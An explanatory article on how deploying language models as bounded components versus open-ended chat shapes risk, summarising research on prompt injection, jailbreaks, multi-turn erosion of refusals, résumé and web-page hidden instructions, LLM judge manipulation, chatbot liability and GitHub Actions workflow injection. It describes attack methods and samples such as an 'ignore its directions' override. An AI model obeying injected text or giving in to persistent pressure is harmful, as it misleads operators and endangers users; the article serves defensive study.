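# Language models as bounded components or as open-ended chat: how the choice affects risk

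## What separates a bounded component from open-ended chat?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text, and organisations use LLMs in two broad ways. A bounded component is a model that does one defined task inside a larger program, where ordinary code limits what goes into the model, what comes out and what may happen as a result. A bank might use one to sort incoming letters by subject. In open-ended chat, the form most people know from ChatGPT, people type anything they like over many turns and the model answers in free text. The same model can serve in both roles because the difference lies in the software around it. Many real systems fall between the two.

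### What a model takes in and puts out

A model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The context window is the text available to the model during this process, including the answer so far. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the far larger body of text used in training. Several of Anthropic's Claude models of 2026 have room for a million tokens, though the company warns that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

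A chat seems continuous because the surrounding program sends the earlier conversation again with every new message. A sentence a user typed in the second turn is therefore still part of the input in the fortieth, unless the program drops it. The input usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions about what the service is for and how it should answer.

On its own, a model produces only text. To look up an order or send an email, it needs a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the surrounding program to do something. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the sequence. The developer first writes a schema, a formal description of the fields and values a request may contain. When the model outputs a request, the developer's code extracts the arguments, runs the operation and adds the result to the context as text. The model then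 continues, perhaps with another request, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason. Developers also use schemas when they need no action, only a few named fields instead of a paragraph of prose.

Two features of this arrangement matter for security. The model can act on the outside world only through code, so there is always a point at which code can block an action. But the result of a tool call, which may be a web page written by a stranger, enters the same context as the operator's instructions.

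### Why instructions and data arrive as one stream

The model receives the system prompt, user message, earlier turns and tool results as a single sequence of tokens, with markers that label each part by role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order of authority, in which system prompts outrank user messages and the model should treat tool output as information rather than instructions.

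Experiments suggest that role labels do much less than developers intend. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activations, which role label surrounded a passage. They used identical passages under every label so that the classifier could not learn from style. They then took a short conversation about gardening and put all of it under the user's label. In the model they studied most closely, style outweighed the label, and passages that sounded like a model's own reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

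Even when nobody is attacking them, models mix up pasted text and the user's own remarks if the boundary between the two isn't explicitly marked. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, built 300 editing tasks in which a user pastes a text and then types a casual remark on the line below. In one case, the user mentioned having barely slept, and the model added a sleepless night to the technical question it was meant to edit. Across 20 models, the remark ended up in the edited text in 7.7% to 66.7% of cases. An extra blank line gave no significant improvement in any model. Explicit markers around the pasted text helped in 19 of the 20, cutting the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 19.0% to 2.0%. The remarks contained no requests, so the test measures confusion about sources and provides little evidence about whether models obey hostile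 commands.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never interprets that text as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation because they only predict the next token. David C concludes that the weakness may never go away entirely, and *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a formal argument for this view.

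### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from the task its operator set. In the direct form, the user writes the text. In a harmless example from IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, a user tells a translation app to ignore its directions and return "Haha pwned!!" as the translation. In the indirect form, which *Not what you've signed up for* introduced in 2023, the text arrives in a document, an email or a web page, and its writer may never have used the system. David C gives the example of a recruitment program that uses a model to score CVs, where a candidate hides a line in their CV asking the model to approve it for interview.

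A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask a model that normally declines to write insults to play a rude pirate. The jailbreak works if the model then writes the insults.

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, which Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, objected to. For Willison, an attack is prompt injection only if someone has joined trusted and untrusted text, so there must be a developer's prompt to subvert (reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). The US standards institute, NIST (2025), instead classes both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections as "direct prompting attacks", and gives the example of an injected jailbreak that overrides a system prompt. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues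 (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, see no need to separate direct from indirect injection.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection are worth distinguishing when comparing designs because they do harm in different ways. A jailbreak does harm through what the model writes, so it needs an output that can contain forbidden content. Prompt injection can do harm through anything the model's output triggers. A component that can return only one of six labels gives a jailbreaker almost nothing to exploit, but an injection can still make it return the wrong label, which may matter a lot.

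### Five questions that place a deployment

Whether a system is closer to a bounded component or to open-ended chat depends on several separate design choices, and a system can be tightly restricted on one and unrestricted on another.

Bounded components and open-ended chat can differ in who is able to write the input. *Risk Management for AI Chatbots* (McCallum, 2023) points out that a public chatbot gives everyone a free text box, and its unsafe inputs could be any stream of human language. Companies had mostly kept other kinds of AI model behind trusted internal systems, or behind filters that might admit only numbers within the range of the training data, and no such filter exists for prose. But a component without a text box can still receive untrusted text, meaning text that someone other than the operator could have written. One that summarises incoming email, for example, takes its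 input from anyone who knows the address.

One difference is the form the output may take. At one extreme the model can write any text, and at the other it fills in a few fields, each with a fixed list of values. Free text can contain a false promise to a customer or a piece of working code. NIST notes the danger when another program uses such output automatically, for example to fill part of a web page or construct a command. Include Security's *LLMs in Applications* advises developers to distrust a model's output as much as the user's input.

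Bounded components and open-ended chat can differ in which actions follow from the model's output. The actions that matter most are those with effects outside the model, such as changing data, moving money or disclosing information. Include Security treats "what can the model access?" as the most important question for a tester, and assumes that a user who can reach the model can in some way reach whatever the model can. Krebs on Security (2026) gives this pessimistic assumption some support, reporting that people had tricked Meta's support chatbot into resetting the passwords of Instagram accounts.

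One difference is how much of the earlier conversation stays in the model's input. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and slips in an instruction to grant a large discount. If the system turns the request into a database query and then deletes the customer's words before the model writes its reply, the instruction is no longer in the input when the model quotes a price. However, if the customer then asks about "the blue one", the system needs the previous turn to understand the question.

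One difference is whether the model receives the results of its actions. In the action selector, the simplest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. A model that does receive them can try a second search when the first one fails, but each result also adds text, possibly written by an attacker, that can influence the next action.

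In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* had proposed a simpler division between workflows, in which developers set the path in code, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. One of its example workflows sorts customer messages into general questions, refund requests and technical support, and sends each to its own procedure. Its example of a promising agent is a customer-support assistant that can look up orders and issue refunds. It advises starting with the simplest design that works and keeping agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. The definitions were welcome because, as Willison complained in a blog post of the same title, most people who use the word "agent" assume that everyone else shares their meaning.

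Whether a system is a workflow or an agent depends on what chooses the next step, not on who wrote the input or how much damage a step can do. A workflow that always ends by sending model-written text to outside addresses could therefore do more harm than an agent that only searches a public manual.

### One shop, two designs

An online shop could use a language model to help with refunds in at least two ways. In version A, a customer writes a refund request, and the model fills in three fields: the customer's intent, from a list of 6 values; the order, from at most 20 of that customer's own recent orders; and the reason, from a list of 8. Ordinary code then applies the shop's refund rules to those values. In version B, a chat assistant discusses anything the customer brings up, looks up orders and can issue refunds itself.

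The comparison includes two more systems. One is a chat with no tools, private data or connection to anything else. The other is a component in a software project that runs unattended whenever a member of the public files a bug report, and its model can run commands on the project's machines.

| | Version A | Version B | Chat with no tools | Unattended component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write the input? | The customer; code supplies the list of orders | The customer | The user | Anyone who files a bug report |
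| What form may the output take? | Three fields, at most 960 combinations | Free text and tool calls | Free text | Free text and commands |
| Which actions can follow? | Whatever the refund code permits for one of the customer's own orders | Order lookups and refunds | None outside the conversation | Almost anything the project's machines allow |
| How much earlier conversation stays? | None | All of it | All of it | None from earlier reports |
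| Do results flow back to the model? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Versions A and B both take free text from a customer who may be dishonest, and the model in version A is just as open to injection as the model in version B. Version A's protection comes from restricting the output after the model produces it. With 6 intents, 20 orders and 8 reasons, there are at most 6 × 20 × 8 = 960 possible outputs, none of which names another customer's order or an amount of money. Include Security recommends a similar arrangement for support chatbots that need to act on customers' accounts, in which the model names an action and the customer's login, which the model cannot access, determines whose account the action affects.

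Version A can still go wrong. The model may pick the wrong order on its own, and a customer may use an injection to make it record "arrived damaged" for a parcel that arrived intact. But that customer could have told the same lie on an ordinary web form, so they gain very little from the injection.

The two remaining columns show that interface and authority are separate properties. The chat with no tools has the most open interface but cannot act, so its risks lie in what it writes and what people do with it. The unattended component has no chat window, but an attacker who takes control of it also controls the machines. A security review that looked only for chat windows would examine this harmless-looking component last, or miss it.

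Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) assesses a system by three properties, regardless of its interface: whether it processes untrustworthy inputs, whether it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and whether it can change anything or communicate with the outside. Under this rule, a system with all three in one session should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. Version B has all three, and so does the unattended component if those machines hold anything sensitive. The chat with no tools has only the first. Version A is harder to classify because its model has no tools, but its three fields feed the code that pays the refund. Its safety depends on what that code will accept.

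## What can go wrong in open-ended chat?

Even a chat assistant with no tools, which cannot issue a refund or delete a file, can give someone dangerous advice, invent a discount that the shop then has to honour, or run up a bill by answering unrelated requests, such as help with homework. These risks arise because users can type anything, the model can reply with anything, and conversations can run long. An assistant with tools, like the one in version B of the shop, has all these risks plus those of its actions.

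### Harmful content

Developers train models to refuse requests for things like weapon designs, and the training usually works when the request is plain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, reports results for single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no system prompt, 94.67% of replies gave no help with the harm. On claude.ai, the company's chat site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. Under Anthropic's strict grading, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. It tended to decline these requests and then add practical detail meant to make drug use safer.

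Resistance to deliberate attack varies much more. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers found many universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse.

A model with no universal jailbreak can still fail on particular requests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports automated attacks on three Claude models. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, confirmed it. Of the attacks tried on all three models, 2.72% succeeded against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1. The newest model, Fable 5.1, was the easiest to break, so operators can't assume that a newer model is safer.

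### Screenshots and other people's homework

Someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot can keep trying until the model gives one bad answer, and doesn't have to show the failed attempts. In *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran several collections of scripted jailbreak conversations against five models and recorded how often an attack worked on the first try and within ten tries. With an older collection called RedQueen, the share of attacks that worked on GPT-4.1-mini rose from 58% on the first try to 93% within ten according to one automatic judge, and from 6% to 22% according to another. Users of any public chat can retry in the same way unless the operator limits them.

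Off-topic use costs money even when the answers are harmless. Operators usually pay for each token a model processes, so they pay for the earlier conversation again with every new message. If each exchange adds 200 tokens, the model processes about 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 164,000 tokens over a 40-exchange conversation, compared with 8,000 for 40 unconnected exchanges of the same size. Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, and topic filters can turn away some off-topic visitors, but a shop that offers a general-purpose assistant still pays for the rest. Version A of the shop doesn't have this problem because it returns only three fields about a refund, so a student can't use it to answer an essay question.

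### What happens when the user persists

Most safety tests consist of one harmful request and one reply. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested what happens when the user keeps pressing after a refusal. They used three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. They tested each model with two harmful requests, one for medical guidance that should come from a professional, such as drug doses, and one for information about building weapons.

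A second copy of the same model played the user, so the attacker was never more capable than its target. The attacker was instructed to keep pursuing the harmful goal. An automatic safety judge, Meta's Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

Salmani and Lewis measure a conversation's length by its depth, the number of messages from both sides after the opening request. The model's first reply is depth 1 and the user's next message is depth 2, so depth 11 is the model's 6th reply and depth 101 is its 51st.

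For the short conversations, the researchers generated two alternative messages at every step, which gave 2¹¹ = 2,048 conversations by depth 11. They judged every reply and repeated the process ten times for each model and request. Branching at every step to depth 101 would have been impossible, so for the long conversations they followed 2,500 unbranched paths for each model and request.

| Model | Request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
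|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 38–61% at depth 11 and 15–44% at depth 101. The decline began at about depth 3 or 4, around the model's second reply, and then slowed. More blatant requests don't seem to explain the decline. After 30 to 40 messages, Llama Guard rated around half or more of the simulated user's messages as safe for much of the rest of the conversation, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions, which stay in the context, make further ones more likely. But they point out that an innocent-looking message can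 still serve a harmful aim, and that their experiment cannot separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of what has built up in it.

The share of safe replies in the table could fall with depth even if the models never became easier to persuade. The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so one that had gone wrong could produce unsafe replies at every later depth. If a model had a constant 5% chance of giving in at each reply and never went back to refusing afterwards, about 74% of its 6th replies would be safe (0.95⁶) but only 7% of its 51st (0.95⁵¹). A patient attacker succeeds either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Deleting old messages should help if they make the model easier to persuade, but if every attempt has the same chance, the attacker can do just as well by opening new conversations.

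The study also tested only three models, all much smaller than the leading ones, and two requests, which cannot represent all harmful requests. Its results depend on one judge. When Song and colleagues compared an earlier version of Llama Guard with human reviewers, it wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless answers from one model and about 2% of those from another. A constant error rate throughout a conversation would distort the levels in the table without creating the decline. But as Salmani and Lewis acknowledge, the judge could create part of the decline if it becomes more likely to flag answers as the conversation turns hostile.

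### Do several messages work better than one?

*MultiBreak* contains 10,389 scripted jailbreak conversations of two to six user messages, covering 2,665 harmful aims. Song and colleagues used another program to write single-message attacks for the same aims. The conversations succeeded more often than the single messages, and the gap widened as they got longer. In the five categories where single messages worked worst, six-message attacks raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

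This supports the view that conversation gives attackers an advantage, but it probably overstates how large that advantage is. Song and colleagues built their collection by keeping the conversations that worked, rewriting promising ones and training the attack generator on the successes. The single-message attacks came from a different generator, so the comparison partly measures which generator writes better attacks.

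*Automating Deception* (2025) isolates the effect of history better, because it compares the same requests with and without the earlier conversation. Adding the history raised the success rate of requests involving illegal activities from 0.70% to 33.50% in GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with only 0.20% of such requests with the history, and on average became very slightly harder to break. Claude 3 Haiku became one percentage point easier to break. In GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini, history made requests for offensive content less likely to succeed. None of these models is current, but the differences between them suggest that a large effect of history is a weakness of particular models rather than of chat in general.

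### Evidence from stronger models

Tests on more capable models agree only partly with Salmani and Lewis. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) set a specially trained attacker model against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 for up to ten rounds. The attacker succeeded in 4 of the 15 conversations, three in the first round and one in the second. In the second-round case, GPT-5.2 refused to write a phishing email, then complied when the attacker presented it as security training. In the other conversations, replies varied at first but settled into refusals by rounds 6 to 10.

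That is nearly the opposite of a steady decline. However, the test covered only 15 conversations, and the attacker had been trained on single messages, so it sometimes strayed from its goal in long exchanges. Each conversation also ended at the first success, so only the more resistant ones reached the later rounds.

Model strength may explain some of the disagreement. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a benchmark of how models answer children, found that weaker models got worse over several turns on most measures, and contrasted them with stronger ones such as Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5-Mini. The weaker models included Llama-3.2-3B, which Salmani and Lewis also tested. These models' emotional support, moral guidance and boundary-setting often worsened more than the safety of their content, so a test that checks only for forbidden content could miss much of the decline.

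Developers' own tests suggest that long conversations remain harder for the strongest models too. In Anthropic's child-safety tests, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave harmless replies to 99.90% of single harmful requests, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of conversations with a simulated user who had a persona, a goal and tactics. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one bad reply can fail a whole conversation. But if each reply independently had a 99.9% chance of being harmless, about 99% of ten-reply conversations would contain no harmful replies, so the simulated user's tactics or the stricter grading must account for much of the gap. With the claude.ai system prompt, the model behaved appropriately in every conversation. Anthropic's reviewers saw the model sometimes relax a limit it had already set, and the company lists sustaining judgments over long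 conversations as an area for improvement.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests with attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns. A model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every allowed attempt. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models, including in longer exchanges, and OpenAI had not used these attackers in training. However, the results don't show whether Astra's replies become less safe as a conversation goes on.

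On balance, small models and some older commercial ones do seem to decline sharply under pressure. In the strongest models, long conversations still expose failures that don't show up in single requests, but there is little evidence of a collapse like the one Salmani and Lewis measured.

### Worse answers and changing opinions

Long conversations can go wrong even without an attacker. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' questions and follow-ups, and scored the answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, and Claude Haiku lost 25 points by the second follow-up. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the growing context isn't necessarily the cause. Either way, a good first answer is a poor guide to the quality of the next one.

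A model's stated opinions can also change. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it a task and then asked the question again. In one version, the task was a ten-round debate with another model about a moral dilemma or about whether to answer a risky request. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 54.7% of cases, and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. GPT-5's figure rose to 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it by presenting information.

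Reading had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts from the opposing side, and GPT-5 on 13.5%. After GPT-5 researched a subject itself, only 1.7% of its positions changed.

Geng and colleagues chose debate questions on which models often disagree, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for an average question. Changing one's mind after a good argument also isn't always a fault. But the researchers also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a position, and GPT-5's choices shifted in 40.6% of cases after a debate. Stated opinions shifted early in a conversation, while actions kept shifting as it went on. In version B of the shop, the shift in actions would matter more, because the model can issue refunds and a customer who kept arguing could influence whether it does.

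### Statements that the operator must answer for

Free text can contain a promise or a false claim about a person, and courts have begun to treat such text as the operator's own. The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay.

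Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal member called "a remarkable submission". In the decision, which GZERO Media quotes, the tribunal member held the airline responsible for everything on its website and wrote that it makes "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a ...". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

A small-claims decision from one province has limited weight elsewhere, but a German appeal-level court reached a similar conclusion on 12 May 2026. A cosmetic surgery business's chatbot had told people that the business's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that the directors held no such titles and that the business used the chatbot to schedule appointments and answer questions. According to the law firm CMS, nobody disputed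 that the statements were false. The business argued only that it was not responsible for them.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm disagreed. It refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and held the doctors responsible regardless of the data used to train it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A consumer organisation had brought the case under unfair-competition law and won an order to stop the claims, so no patient had to prove a loss. The judgment was not yet final when Eckert described it in June.

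In June 2026, a court in Munich applied similar reasoning to Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries shown above search results rather than a customer chat. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google left the text uncorrected even after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter. Google argued that users know AI answers can be wrong and can check them. The court rejected this argument. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) quotes the court as calling the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the court found a disclaimer insufficient and issued a temporary injunction, and Google announced an appeal.

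The law is less settled on whether a business must honour a bargain that its chatbot invented. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary, starts from an anonymous post of February 2026 in which a British business owner said a chat assistant had invented an 80% discount for a customer, who then placed an order worth more than £8,000. Nobody has confirmed the story. The commentary argues from apparent authority, the rule that a business can be bound by someone whom customers reasonably believe to speak for it. That belief would be harder to defend if the offer were obviously absurd. The German rulings don't help settle the question because they concern false statements of fact rather than contracts.

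None of the harm in the three decided cases required a tool call. An operator can therefore be held responsible for what a chat assistant writes even if the assistant has no power to do anything else. The Munich case shows that this risk remains without a chat window if the public can read text that a model composed freely. Version A of the shop avoids this risk because none of its 960 possible outputs is a sentence.

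### Vulnerable users

Some users of a widely used chat service will be in crisis. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gave an initial estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's estimates of about 0.15% for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and about 0.15% for emotional dependence. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million. The categories overlap, and the detection is rough. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT contributed to these problems, since people who are already unwell may turn to a chatbot for help.

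The lawsuits make much stronger claims, most of which remain allegations. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in Florida in October 2024, a mother alleges that a companion chatbot failed to redirect her child's suicidal discussions and sometimes reinforced them. The child died, but a complaint does not prove that the chatbot contributed. Salmani and Lewis discuss this suit and press reports about a Belgian user who died after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. They say that such accounts do not establish causation.

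OpenAI faces similar claims. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that, in a suit over the death of an American teenager, the company denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit in which a pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led to a delay in seeking care before a massive pulmonary embolism.

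Controlled tests can show how a model responds to signs of distress, but not how those responses affect a person over months. The experiment by Salmani and Lewis doesn't show either, because its simulated user was trying to extract forbidden information, which a distressed person usually isn't doing. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra are more relevant because they include conversations about self-harm. Typically no single message in these conversations reveals the danger, so the model has to recognise it from the whole exchange. Astra improved on these tests. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes further evaluations that simulate extended conversations.

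Simulations may differ from what people actually write. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) argue that mental-health evaluations rely mainly on small, simulated test sets whose relation to real use is unknown. The criticism is fair, though several of them work for Slingshot AI, which has a commercial interest in the field.

Chatbots can harm vulnerable users even when they don't generate free text. The US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot Tessa in 2023 after users reported that it repeatedly recommended weight loss and calorie restriction to people with eating disorders. Salmani and Lewis describe Tessa as rule-based rather than generative. Restricting a system to prepared answers prevents unexpected text, but someone still has to check that those answers are safe for the people who will receive them.

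## What can go wrong when the model is embedded and nobody chats with it?

A model that sorts a bank's letters, with no chat window and only a subject label as output, avoids several of the risks of chat. Nobody can keep pressing it over forty turns until it gives in, or get it to write an essay or promise a discount. But strangers still write the letters, and each label still leads to some action. A letter can contain instructions, or wording that influences the model without instructing it, and the next program may act on a label that it should check first.

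### Instructions hidden in the data

Indirect prompt injection can happen without a chat window, because the instructions only have to be in text that the model will read. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that site owners and contributors, as well as outright attackers, can put such instructions into web pages.

*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes hidden instructions to AI systems on live web pages. One page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It also contained hidden instructions for an AI ad checker to approve the ad. Nobody chats with an ad checker, and its output may be a single word, but the scammer still benefits if that word approves the ad.

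Other pages had hidden text aimed at deleting data, making payments or leaking private information. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of an attack like the one on the glasses page working against an ad checker in use. The pages are good evidence that people attempt these attacks, but much weaker evidence that the attacks work.

How much harm an injection can do depends on what the model's output can trigger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once a model has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with effects outside the model. In their example, a program finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model both reads the files and sends the email, a malicious file could make it send other files to an attacker. But if a separate model only answers yes or no for each file, a malicious file can at most get a wrong yes,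 and its author could also have got a yes by supplying a real invoice.

### A wrong verdict in the right format

A wrong yes is more serious when the component's whole purpose is to give a verdict, as in hiring. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models ranked ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job, all with five years' experience. When the researchers added a sentence to one résumé calling the candidate exceptionally well qualified, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up 4.2 places on average, and GPT-4o-mini 0.6 places. A sentence telling the model to rate the candidate above everyone else produced gains of 4.1 and 2.4 places respectively. A schema check would not have caught this, because the output was still a ranking of ten people.

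In another test, half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five. The direct instruction moved a less experienced candidate up 6.5 places on average in DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking. If the model otherwise put the five experienced candidates first, the rest would average eighth place, so a gain of 6.5 would take one of them to first or second. With this model and this instruction, weaker candidates therefore seem to have usually outranked stronger ones, though Baxi and colleagues say this happens "occasionally".

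The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick, and it almost vanished when DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked equally qualified candidates and about 80% of them used it. Neither model is current, and the experiment measured a candidate's quality only by years of experience, so the size of the effect in real hiring is unknown.

Some job applicants hide text in their résumés, but the text is rarely a command to the model. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ for text that software extracts but a reader can't see, such as white letters on a white page. Their detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%, and manual checks suggest that about 86% of its flags are correct. In over 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text was professional content, such as a list of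 skills. Some examples date from 2019, when applicants were probably trying to beat keyword searches.

General-purpose injection detectors do badly on résumés because a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptArmor caught 7 and PromptGuard caught 5. DataSentinel caught 87, but fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. The researchers' own detectors worked better because they compared the visible page with the extracted text.

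Text can also sway a model's verdict without hiding anything. Developers often use a model as a judge, for example to choose the better of two answers. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges by changing the presentation of answers but not their substance. Fake citations changed about 30% of verdicts for every judge that generates text, including Anthropic's Opus with extended reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone reversed most verdicts. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) warns of a similar weakness in product rankings, which repeated reviews can distort without adding any facts about the product.

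Stronger models resist the crudest manipulation better. In *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025), a test of AI reviewers for scientific papers, proprietary models seldom turned a clear rejection into an acceptance, but some of their scores still shifted. Even a small shift can get a paper accepted if it was just below the threshold. An operator also can't assume that its judge is as robust as someone else's. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, cites a benchmark in which changing only the prompt template altered robustness by up to 40 percentage points.

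### Output that another program trusts

Model output becomes dangerous when a program puts it where other software will interpret it as code. A browser may run a script in a web page, a database executes the queries it receives, and a shell (the program that accepts typed commands) runs the commands it receives. Parameterised queries protect a database when the model supplies only a value, such as a customer's name, but not when the model writes the query itself.

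The best evidence on how often developers make this mistake comes from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Its Actions service runs automated jobs when something happens in a project, such as when a member of the public files an issue (usually a bug report or request). Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 13,392 jobs that use AI. Their software traced text from strangers into the model and then into later steps, and they reviewed each of its warnings by hand.

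They judged 496 of the jobs exploitable, or 3.7%. In 419 of these, a later script used the model's output without an adequate check. In 103, the model had tools that an attacker could misuse, and 26 jobs had both problems.

Most of the exploitable jobs did not use an agent. Of these, 393 used *ai-inference*, a ready-made step that sends text to a model and returns the reply. The model has no tools and never receives the results of what happens next. About half of the 795 jobs that used this step were exploitable, compared with only 13 of the 5,212 jobs that used Anthropic's *claude-code-action*, which does give the model tools.

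This doesn't mean that giving a model tools makes it safer, because Anthropic's step has a setting that controls who can trigger it and *ai-inference* has none. Many of the exploitable jobs may also be copies of one another. Of the 26 cases in which maintainers responded to the researchers, seven were in a file called *summary.yml*, which suggests a shared template.

The seriousness of the flaws varies too. In OpenAI's Codex project, a stranger could influence the labels on new issues because a model chose them and a script applied them. That is a nuisance, but 307 of the 496 cases involved running commands or other tools. Wang and colleagues reviewed the jobs to establish that they were exploitable, and did not attack live projects. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases when the study came out.

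Developers who would never run a stranger's text as a command may still run a model's summary of that text, perhaps because the summary seems to come from their own system.

### Errors that nobody reads

When an embedded component puts the wrong label on a letter, the letter goes to the wrong queue, and there is no chat user to notice the mistake and complain. In a chat, the user reads every reply, and some users complain, which is how the National Eating Disorders Association learned that its chatbot Tessa was giving harmful advice.

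Suppose a component sorts 10,000 letters a day and misdirects 1% of them, or 100 letters. An employee who checks 50 a day at random will find only one error every two days on average, and may take it for a one-off. A single model with a single prompt will also probably misread every copy of a confusing form in the same way, whereas twenty clerks would make different mistakes and some would ask a colleague. Thousands of customers could therefore get the same wrong treatment before anyone compares their cases.

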